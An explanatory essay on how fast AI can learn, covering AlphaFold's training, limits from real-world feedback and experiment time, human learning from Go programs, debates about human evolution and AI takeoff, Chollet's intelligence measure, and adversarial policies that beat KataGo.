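The network keeps one table of the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions. It uses each table to update the other over 48 blocks of layers. It compares pairs in groups of three, because the distances between three positions have to form a possible triangle. If position A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be 20 from C. A final part of the network places each amino acid in space as a separate rigid piece and adjusts all the pieces. The network then takes its output as input and improves it over several rounds.

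During training, the main part of the loss compares the prediction with the measured structure from the viewpoint of each amino acid:

loss = average over k and i of min(‖x_i⁽ᵏ⁾ − y_i⁽ᵏ⁾‖, d)

Here x_i⁽ᵏ⁾ is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, y_i⁽ᵏ⁾ is its measured position from the same viewpoint, and d limits how much any one error can count. This score can be computed automatically, but only for proteins whose structures have been measured.

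DeepMind also used proteins whose structures had not been measured. A first version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences. The team kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores and trained a new network on a mixture of these and measured structures, which made it considerably more accurate. As in self-play, the system learned from its own output. But no rules determined whether a prediction was right, so DeepMind had to rely on the network's estimate of its own accuracy.

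Training AlphaFold took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. The trained system can predict the structure of a typical protein in about a minute on one GPU. Its accuracy falls substantially when the databases contain fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins.

### Facts that someone has to gather

AlphaFold is as narrow as AlphaGo Zero, and its training was almost as short, but the protein structures it learned from took decades to measure. Even at six months per protein, 100,000 structures represent 50,000 years of laboratory work, shared among many groups. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, a 2025 review, credits better experimental techniques with producing enough structures for machine learning to work.

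According to Yudkowsky, his opponents assume, first, that the world holds many facts that even a very fast AI would find hard to learn. Protein structure supports this. In principle, a program could calculate a protein's shape from the forces between its atoms, but Jumper and colleagues note that the calculation is intractable for even moderate-sized proteins and that models of the physics aren't accurate enough. A team with AlphaFold's design but no measurements would have had to spend years in the laboratory collecting them.

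AlphaFold didn't need most of the facts, so the slow work of gathering them held up this domain only until people had enough. It learned from an archive of about 170,000 structures, some of them of the same protein, and *Structural biology*, a 2023 review, reports that a public database now offers about 200 million predictions. These vary in reliability, but they show that a relatively small number of measurements can be enough to predict many more structures. AlphaFold also absorbed decades of results in days, contrary to the third part of the assumption, that AI can't take in human knowledge quickly.

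DeepMind was fortunate that biologists had put their results in one public archive, in a standard form. Few fields have a similar archive. Where nobody has made the measurements, an AI has to wait for them as people do, unless it can find a faster way to get them.

### Learning from use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think most important tasks involve this kind of waiting. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work from 2025, Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess" and distinguishes three limits on human ability. In chess, the limit is computation. People can't calculate far enough ahead, so a computer can greatly outperform them. In writing, the limit is intrinsic to the task, so there may be little room to do much better than the best people. In medical research, the limit is missing knowledge.

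He also argues that games and exams measure the wrong thing. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. In the terms used above, the exam's score is automatic but not faithful to the job.

The two men expect the need for real-world feedback to limit the speed of further progress. Narayanan says that AI can no longer improve by learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Cotra says this causes delays because developers have to wait for data from use and people may be reluctant to be test subjects while a system still makes mistakes. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because they kept meeting unusual situations. Another of the pair's examples, reported in the magazine Prospect, is that hospital programs for predicting conditions such as sepsis often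 failed in real use.

Some of their argument is about how quickly people adopt AI, not how capable it is. A cautious hospital may refuse to use a good diagnostic program, but that doesn't make the program worse. Caution slows the program's learning only if the program needs the hospital's results to improve. This was often true of self-driving cars. A program that writes software gets much of its feedback from running code, which doesn't require customers.

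### The big world hypothesis

Sutton, who stressed general methods and computing power in *The Bitter Lesson*, sees a different obstacle: the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has only approximations of it and has to keep updating them. He and his former student Khurram Javed explain this view, their "big world hypothesis", in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. As BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* explains, this means that no model can learn everything it needs in advance.

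Making the agent bigger doesn't remove the problem. The 2025 paper *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* treats the agent as part of its environment, so the environment always contains more than the agent does. Earlier versions of the problem limited the agent's size directly, and the best agents in them kept adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution.

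Go is a small world whose rules never change, so DeepMind could stop training AlphaGo Zero after three days and the finished network stayed just as good. A program that sets prices for a shop would face new products, new customers and competitors who respond to its prices, so what it had learned would slowly go out of date.

If Sutton and Javed are right, a single short training run can't produce a system that stays competent across the whole economy. But an agent that keeps learning could still learn fast, especially if many copies shared what they learned. Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, so they don't see the size of the world as a reason to expect AI to fail.

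### Ways to get feedback faster

A learner without an exact simulator may be able to learn an approximate one. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* proposes doing this where real practice is expensive. Developers can also build simulators by hand. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes SimWorld, a detailed virtual world for training agents, built with a video-game engine. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data, which a computer generates in place of real experience, "a big mistake". However, Amii's summary of a talk by Sutton, *The OaK Architecture* (2025), lists world models among the things agents need. The two views are compatible if the agent keeps correcting its model against the world.

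A learned simulator's errors compound over many steps. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all of a 100-step plan right only 37% of the time. A learner may also discover actions that succeed only because the simulator is wrong, so developers still need real trials to check the results.

Running trials in parallel works well for collecting rare events. Suppose a dangerous situation on the road occurs on average once in a million miles. A developer needs about 3 million miles of driving for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One car driving 100 miles a day would take 82 years, but 1,000 cars would take a month. Mistakes can still do serious harm, because the cars have to face the situation on real roads.

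A better learner may also need fewer trials. It can choose experiments likely to reveal the most and learn more from each result, as KataGo and EfficientZero did in games.

### When experiments take a fixed time

Faster thinking has a limited effect if each experiment takes a fixed time. Suppose a laboratory wants to improve an enzyme. Each round of work consists of t weeks of analysis and planning followed by an experiment that takes e weeks, and each round depends on the last result. If an AI does the analysis and planning k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

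(t + e) / (t/k + e)

This factor stays below 1 + t/e however large k becomes. If each of 20 rounds took 9 weeks of thinking and 3 weeks for the experiment, the project would take 240 weeks without AI.

| Change | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is 10 times faster | 78 weeks | 3.1 |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 61.8 weeks | 3.9 |
| Thinking takes no time | 60 weeks | 4 |
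| Thinking takes no time, and 5 rounds are enough | 15 weeks | 16 |
| As above, and a simulator replaces 3 of the 5 rounds | 6 weeks | 40 |

Once thinking is 10 times faster, speeding it up further saves at most another 18 weeks. Reducing the number of rounds saves much more. So the laboratory would benefit more from an AI that chose better experiments than from one that only thought faster.

Parallel experiments help less here than with cars, because each round depends on the one before. The laboratory could run the next experiment for every possible result in advance. If each experiment has three possible results, running two rounds at once takes 4 experiments, the first one and a follow-up for each possible result. Running five rounds at once takes 121, and running all 20 takes about 1.7 billion. An AI that needs only five rounds could finish in three weeks if the laboratory had room for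 121 experiments.

A research project can't be shorter than a single experiment. Waiting three weeks for an enzyme experiment is tolerable, but a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Researchers can shorten the trial only if they find an earlier sign, such as a change in cholesterol, that reliably predicts the outcome.

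## Cultural accumulation and the human brain

A Go player can try a new move and learn the result the same day, yet people needed centuries to build up what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. They did it through cultural accumulation, which *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu et al., 2024) traces to two processes: discovery, when someone works out something new, and social learning, or transmission, when others pick it up.

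A simple model shows how either process can hold progress back:

K_{n+1} = f × K_n + d

If each generation inherits a fraction f of the previous generation's knowledge and discovers d new ideas, and f and d stay the same, knowledge levels off at d / (1 − f). At that point, each generation loses as much as it discovers. A community that discovers 10 ideas per generation levels off at 20 ideas if it passes on half its knowledge, 100 if it passes on 90%, and 1,000 if it passes on 99%. So a tradition can grow slowly because people discover little or because they lose much of what they discover.

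AlphaGo Zero also accumulated knowledge, but it lost very little between rounds because training continued from the parameters it already had, whereas a human beginner spends years learning what the teacher already knows. Each batch of 25,000 games took about 22 minutes, and the three-day run had 196 batches. If each batch counts as a generation, the program went through about twice as many generations as people have had in 2,500 years of Go.

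If human Go progressed slowly because good moves were hard to discover, those moves should spread quickly once someone finds them. The programs of 2016 and 2017 tested this by suddenly giving professionals a large supply of better moves.

### 5.8 million professional moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position they had KataGo choose its own move, and then compared the chances of winning after the two moves:

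quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the quality of the player's move is 97%. The team then estimated how quality changed from year to year, allowing for differences between players.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, quality hardly rose between 1950 and 2016. It improved sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available. Players also became more inventive. In each game, the team looked for the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. As the records grow, this move tends to come later, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

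Familiar moves improved by about 0.60 percentage points after 2016, and novel ones by about 1.11. Novel moves had previously been 0.61 points worse than familiar ones, so most of that gap closed. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move would add up to about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved. That would raise the chance of winning an even game from 50% to 68%, by KataGo's estimate.

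Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory should not help:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% also improved after 2016.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Quality still improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, which should have taken them out of any sequence they had memorised.
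- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before 2016, so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. However, the tests are best at ruling out the memorisation of whole openings. Much of Go is local, so a player can memorise a corner sequence and use it even when the full board position is new. A player may also have copied a move from a program that disagreed with KataGo. Players could therefore have copied a good deal, though probably not enough to explain all of the improvement.

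### What the flat line may hide

The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, while professional games average more than 200. Shin and colleagues chose this range because earlier work had found that players learned from AI mainly in the opening. If professionals got better at middle-game fighting or the endgame between 1950 and 2016, the study would have missed it.

Allowing for differences between players creates a bigger problem. Suppose each new generation of professionals starts out one point better than the last, because its teachers know more, and each player stays at the same level throughout their career. Average quality would rise steadily, but the statistical model would count the whole rise as differences between players and estimate no change from year to year. The flat line therefore shows that players didn't improve much during their careers, but it may hide improvement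 between generations, which is what cultural accumulation would produce.

Other records suggest that human play did improve over the long run. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 300 years of games, in which human moves increasingly matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The match rate rose steeply from 2017, but it had been growing long before any such program existed. It is an imperfect measure of quality, because two different moves can be equally good, but if human play had stagnated, it would probably not have moved towards the program's choices.

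Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined the first moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. Openings that were common in Japan for hundreds of years have almost vanished. In the early 1930s young professionals tried many radically different ones, most of which died out after the Second World War. AI disrupted openings only briefly and modestly, because programs trained through self-play tended to play the same families of openings that people had settled on during the twentieth century. Beheim thinks AlphaGo's style would have been revolutionary to the players of 1916, but not necessarily to those of 2016.

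His data also suggest why discovery took so long. Only 2,930 games by 305 players survive from 1600 to 1867. If a new opening raised the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, players who judged it by results alone would need about 20,000 games to have a good chance of noticing the difference. Even a gain of five percentage points would take about 800 games to notice. Players can also judge an opening by looking ahead, but they can't look far enough to settle most questions about the first few moves. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, played millions of games and averaged over them.

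Opinions about moves, by contrast, could spread quickly. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised a popular eighth move, and it soon disappeared from professional play even though it had been winning at a respectable rate. Fast transmission can also reduce discovery, because few people test alternatives once everyone follows the same experts. Beheim found the greatest variety of openings when players formed many small communities, and the least when the population was largest and best connected.

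### When players could question the program

AlphaGo's games were public from 2016, but professionals didn't have the program. In October 2017 they got Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's method. For any position, it showed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, compared these two periods in 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. On average, a player's move gave a chance of winning 3.52 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's choice. This gap barely narrowed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves.

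Military service provided another comparison, because Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months and conscripts could not use the program. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that the conscripts did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Conscripts probably also had less time to study and fewer strong opponents, so the difference may not be due to the program alone.

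*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a separate analysis of 749,190 moves, also found the largest gains early in the game, and larger gains among young players. According to Bilalić and his co-authors' summary of this work, move quality was stable until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. The two groups date the start of the improvement some months apart, but both connect it with programs that players could run themselves.

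Shin, Kim and Kim think players learned because they could see the program's reasoning. The essayist Henrik Karlsson suspects that they saw a huge number of good moves and absorbed the patterns. A strong amateur who replied to him argued that both could be true. A single good move is hard to learn from, because a small change nearby can make it bad. With the program, a player can try the obvious reply, see how the program responds, and find the one stone that makes the move work.

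### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's chess

A chess study tested more directly whether people can learn what a program has discovered. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that were missing from human games, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

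While the network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as another list, v, which picks out a pattern in z. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose (+) with a worse line that it had considered and rejected (−), and found the v that satisfied

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, so the condition requires the pattern to be at least as strong in the chosen line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps the pattern simple. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

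The researchers kept only the patterns that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because the patterns in human games explained them too well. The weaker network needed far less training to learn a concept from a teacher's examples than to discover it. Brief training on a small set of examples brought it to a level on those positions that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

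Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop solely to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it. The weakened pawn later made it possible to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces. The grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move instead.

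Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group that studied other puzzles. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, although the researchers think players this strong look for such moves anyway. The concepts had also passed a test of whether a network could learn them, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

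### How fast good moves spread

Karlsson compares the change in Go to the four-minute mile, which runners thought impossible until Roger Bannister ran it. Others soon did too. On this reading, discovering good moves was the slow part, and people learn them quickly once someone has found them. Karlsson originally claimed that the weakest professionals now played better than the strongest had before AI, but he withdrew this after Gwern Branwen pointed out that the graph showed only the average quality of moves.

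This interpretation fits the opening. Professionals who had barely improved during their careers got better within two years of having a strong program at home. But they did not improve in 2016, when they could already study AlphaGo's games, so seeing good moves was not enough. They needed a program they could question about any position, as often as they liked, which no human innovator had offered.

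The programs' skill in the rest of the game has spread much less to human players. Beheim puts the best human ratings below 3,900, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. A player can learn an opening from a book or a screen, but has to develop the judgement and calculation for a new middle-game position through practice, and that skill is lost when the player retires. So human openings were probably limited by the difficulty of discovering better moves, and the rest of human play by the difficulty of passing on skill. AlphaGo Zero's advantage over human players therefore comes partly from the fact that all its skill can be copied exactly, which would help even a program that learned no better than a person.

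### Three explanations of the human lead

Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute about chimpanzees also centers on discovery and transmission. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated around six or seven million years ago. Chimpanzees still use simple tools, such as stones for cracking nuts, while people have built cities and visited the Moon. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but its basic plan is very similar.

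Yudkowsky attributes the difference between humans and chimpanzees to a better learning algorithm. Six million years is a short time for evolution to produce complicated new parts, so he infers that a few changes to an ape brain, and more of the same tissue, made an enormous difference. Attempts to raise chimpanzees like human children show that exposure to human culture isn't enough. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Over nine months she learned to follow many spoken requests but never learned to speak. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could also improve abruptly when developers find the right few changes, and a system with the better algorithm would soon pick up whatever knowledge it lacked.

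The main difficulty for this explanation is timing. People with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and science much later. Yudkowsky could reply that even excellent learners need a long time when they start with nothing, but then the algorithm alone doesn't explain the size of the gap between people and chimpanzees today, which also reflects thousands of generations of accumulated culture.

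Hanson thinks the decisive change was that our ancestors became able to copy one another well enough for knowledge to build up. A small addition to the model shows why this could have a large effect. Existing knowledge helps people to find more, so let each generation also discover an extra g for every unit it inherits:

K_{n+1} = (f + g) × K_n + d

Knowledge levels off if f + g is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. With f at 0.90, g at 0.05 and d at 1, a species levels off at 20 ideas. If f is 0.97 instead, knowledge eventually grows by 2% a generation and doubles about every 35 generations. This difference comes entirely from slightly better copying, since both species are equally good at discovering things.

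The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected much of the evidence for the importance of culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha ate nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless carefully prepared. The explorers skipped part of the preparation and grew weaker, and both leaders died. Another member, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone else, but they couldn't work out in a few months what the local people had learned over many generations.

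Henrich also describes communities that lost knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Inuit of north-western Greenland killed many of the people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors went without both for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. Other evidence on the effect of community size is mixed. Beheim notes that Pacific islands with more people had more complex sets of tools, but that music and language don't clearly change faster in larger populations.

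If the threshold explains the human lead, AI has no similar jump ahead of it, because computers already copy information almost perfectly. An AI's power would depend mostly on the knowledge it could draw on. A clever system without access to what others know would be as badly placed as Burke and Wills. But a large population of AI systems that shared everything they learned could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

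Henrich combines the threshold with changes in the brain. Once there was useful knowledge to copy, people who learned better from others had more surviving children. Selection then favoured larger brains and longer childhoods, which let people store more knowledge and made good learners even more successful. There is clear evidence that culture can change human genes. After people began to keep cattle, for example, genes that let adults digest milk spread through several populations. The early human brain roughly tripled in size over more than two million years, during which people already made stone tools. This timing fits Henrich's account but doesn't prove that tools caused the growth.

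On this account, the algorithm and the content each kept raising the value of the other, so neither deserves most of the credit. For AI, this suggests a long acceleration in which better methods and more knowledge drive each other, rather than one decisive insight. Its speed would depend on the length of each round. In humans, each round took many generations because genes had to spread, but developers can change an AI's algorithm in weeks.

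### Apes and toddlers

If people had become better at learning everything, young children should do better than apes on every kind of problem. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half.

On tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the two ape species 33–36%. The difference was largest in learning from a demonstration, where the children solved most of the problems and the apes solved very few.

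This supports Hanson and Henrich, since the children's advantage was in the skills needed for transmission. Some primatologists objected that the comparison favoured the children, because they interacted with adults of their own species and the apes did not. The tests also measured what each participant could already do, not how quickly it learned. Children later overtake apes on physical problems as well, partly because adults teach them and perhaps partly because their brains are still growing.

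Yudkowsky can also accept the result, because a brain that learns well from others has a better learning algorithm in at least one respect. The disagreement is about how general the improvement was. A broad improvement in learning would also have helped a person living alone, whereas better copying helps only when there is someone worth copying.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano offers another reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human jump. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he points out that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in the forest, not for technology, science or passing on culture. People outdo chimpanzees by much less at the tasks evolution selected for. Because the other abilities had not been selected for, simple changes that would greatly improve them could remain unused for millions of years. Once those abilities became useful for survival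 and reproduction, selection quickly shifted towards them.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful and measure how well they succeed. This is one reason Christiano expects steady progress, with no leap like the one from chimpanzees to people.

This argument is strong when developers can measure what they want, but weaker when they train on a substitute, such as predicting text or passing tests, and hope that broader ability follows. An important skill could then go unnoticed, much as the capacity for culture did in apes. The argument also leaves open how fast steady progress would be. Evolution took hundreds of thousands of years to go from early humans to modern ones, but a comparable improvement in AI could be smooth and still take only a year or two.

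### The transmission bottleneck

The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains. People who expect one often cite human evolution as a precedent. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI training doesn't share.

Pope starts by comparing evolution, which adjusts genes once per generation, with the brain, which adjusts itself all the time. Even at one adjustment a second, a brain would make almost 800 million in 25 years. Before culture, though, nearly everything an animal learned disappeared when it died, because learning doesn't change genes. The human genome, at about 750 megabytes, is also far too small to describe the connections in an adult brain. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned, and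 progress went from the speed of evolution to the speed of learning.

Pope argues that AI developers have no such store of lost learning to recover. Training changes a network's parameters directly, and developers can copy the parameters, keep the data and use both for the next system. Humans made a large, one-time gain when the bottleneck opened, but AI has had the benefit from the start. Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast in other ways, for instance if AI systems took over AI research.

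One problem with the argument is that AI systems still lose some of what they learn. A system may spend days working out how a company's software fits together and keep none of it when the session ends, unless someone saves the record and trains on it. Systems that kept and shared such lessons might improve sharply. This would remove a smaller bottleneck than the one Pope describes, because developers can already save the most useful records, while animals could save nothing.

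Transmission also can't explain where the knowledge came from. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, stresses that people invented everything from farming to nuclear physics with one brain design and no outside teacher. An AI that could do the same might surpass human knowledge without passing through any bottleneck. Pope's argument therefore weakens human evolution as evidence for a sudden jump, but it doesn't rule out a jump in the ability to make discoveries.

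### Generations of learning agents

Cook and colleagues tested whether artificial agents benefit from dividing their learning among generations. Each new agent learned a task while it could watch the best agent of the previous generation. It was rewarded only for doing the task well, not for imitation. The chance that it could see the older agent fell steadily from 100% to zero, so by the end it had to do the task alone and could serve as an example for the next generation. They compared these agents with a single agent that had as much experience as all the generations combined.

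The agents had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, find goals in the right order on a small grid they could only partly see, or find a short route through cities whose positions they didn't fully know. In one version of the experiment, each generation trained from random parameters. On the digit task, agents that had learned from one earlier generation beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. Learning across generations also beat training a single agent on the grid and route tasks, though results on the route task improved little after the second generation. In another version, the parameters stayed fixed and agents passed on only what they had learned within one episode. Learning across generations again did better.

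The single agents did worse because they settled too early on whatever they had learned first. A new agent could copy what worked without inheriting the old habits. It also helped to partly restart a single agent by resetting the last two layers of its network. Combining resets with generations worked best. Human Go offers a loose parallel, since young professionals led the experiments of the 1930s and young players later gained most from AI.

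On the digit task, agents that had trained with a very accurate demonstrator became poor at building on earlier generations, because they relied on copying and explored too little. Agents that had trained with a very unreliable demonstrator never learned to copy. Agents did best when they had trained with a demonstrator that was useful but often wrong.

The tasks were small, and the researchers chose which agent in each generation the next generation would watch. The results still go against the idea that accumulation across generations only compensates for short human lives and poor memories. The artificial agents had neither limitation, yet a series of fresh learners learned more than a single agent given the same total amount of experience.

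## Skill in one domain and the ability to learn many

People use "intelligence" to mean skill at a task, the speed at which a system acquires skill, or the range of tasks it can learn. Skill differs from the ability to learn, and a newcomer in Cook and colleagues' experiment could be a better learner than a more skilled agent that had trained for longer. AlphaGo Zero had extraordinary skill at Go but almost no range, and whether it learned fast depends on how speed is measured.

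### Learning and competence

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that the usual definitions of very advanced AI confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because the child learns well, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can already do. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can't form long-term memories because of a drug or a brain disorder. This person could still solve hard problems, and we would still call the scientist intelligent.

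A person can lose part of the ability to learn. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form new memories of events, but he still got better at tracing a star in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised.

AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. They train a system, then release a version whose parameters stay fixed. A reinforcement learning program needs rewards only while it trains. Drexler adds that a person learns from a single life, one event at a time, whereas developers can pool the experience of many copies of a system.

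The table gives a rough judgement of how some learners compare.

| | Skill now | Speed of acquiring skill | Range of tasks it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero in training | None at first | Three days, but 4.9 million games | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero after training | Better than any person at Go | None | None |
| A child | Low at most tasks | Slow in years, fast for the amount of practice | Very wide |
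| An expert who cannot form new memories | High in one field | Almost none | Almost none |
| A language model of late 2026 | High in many fields, but uneven | Fast within a session, though it usually keeps nothing afterwards | Wide for work on a computer, much narrower for physical work |

The rows for AlphaGo Zero differ because the program that won the matches had stopped learning. DeepMind's training method did the learning, and a later version of it also learned chess and shogi. Yudkowsky is referring to the method when he says that AlphaGo Zero learned in three days, but his claim that it lacked general intelligence is true of both the method and the program.

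Drexler describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he thinks a pool of separate systems could have it even if no single system did. By this standard, DeepMind as a whole had general intelligence in 2017, though nearly all of it came from its staff.

### What Chollet's formula divides by what

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet makes a similar distinction and expresses it as a formula. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given what the system already knows and how much experience it gets. He calls a training method an "intelligent system" and the frozen program it produces a "skill program". High skill belongs to the program and doesn't by itself show that the method behind it is intelligent.

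For a chosen range of tasks, his measure is

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ_C Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that someone places on solving it. C is a possible course of training that leads to that skill, and Pr(C) is its probability. The other three quantities are shares of the shortest program that would solve the task:

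- P, for priors, is the share that the system already contains before it trains.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that is new to the system during training. Repetition of something it has already absorbed doesn't count.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that remains unexplained by the system's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. It is high when the test differs a lot from the practice.

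In words, the formula divides skill at tasks that demand adaptation by the knowledge a system started with plus the information it received.

Suppose two learners reach the same level at the same game, and both start with priors of 0.2. One plays a few games (experience 0.3) and then meets many unfamiliar situations (difficulty 0.6). It scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2. The other practises until it has met nearly every kind of situation, so its experience is 0.8 and its difficulty only 0.06. It scores 0.06 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.06. In this invented example, heavy practice lowers the score in two ways, by adding experience and by leaving less that is new in the test.

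Chollet thinks that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited practice. He describes a program that stores every situation it has met, together with a good action for each. In a new situation, it repeats the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, the program could do well at any video game for which a computer can generate unlimited practice, but it would never get better at handling unfamiliar situations. Developers can also give a program skill by writing knowledge into it by hand, as they did with earlier chess programs.

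Unlike a lookup table, AlphaGo Zero must have generalised a great deal within Go. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, and the program's three-day training run covered about a billion, so most of the positions in its matches had not appeared in training. Chollet would reply that this generalisation is local, extending only to new cases of a familiar task, and is little evidence of an ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

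The formula has a more awkward consequence for Go because it doesn't include computation. It measures a solution by the length of the shortest program that plays well enough, however long that program takes to run. A program that followed every line of play to the end of the game would be short. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and a search procedure, so on a strict reading it contained nearly the whole solution before its first game and learned almost nothing in three days, though most people would say it learned a lot. Chollet mentions that researchers could add computation, time or energy to the measure, but he leaves them out.

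He claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes much the same view. One of its speakers accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that this is everything people mean by the word. The expert who can't form memories is a good example of what the definition leaves out.

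Chollet also explains why skill at board games once looked like good evidence of general ability. People learn to play chess by using general abilities such as planning, memory and study, and early AI researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities. But a program can play well without them, so we can't infer general ability from its skill as we can from a person's.

### Rings of stones

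A program that has learned only the kinds of position its training produced may be vulnerable to an opponent that creates a different kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes such an attack on KataGo. Researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo's stones form a ring around it, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo rates its position as safe until it is too late to save the ring. More search helps surprisingly little. The attack could still succeed when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, over 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used.

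The attacker was not good at Go, and human amateurs could beat it easily. So KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe this, since each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, practised the ring attack and won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also beat other superhuman programs the same way, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

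*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports on three defences meant to protect Go AIs from adversarial attacks. The researchers tested each defence by training a new attacker against it.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the attacks | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A new network of a different design, a vision transformer | 78% |

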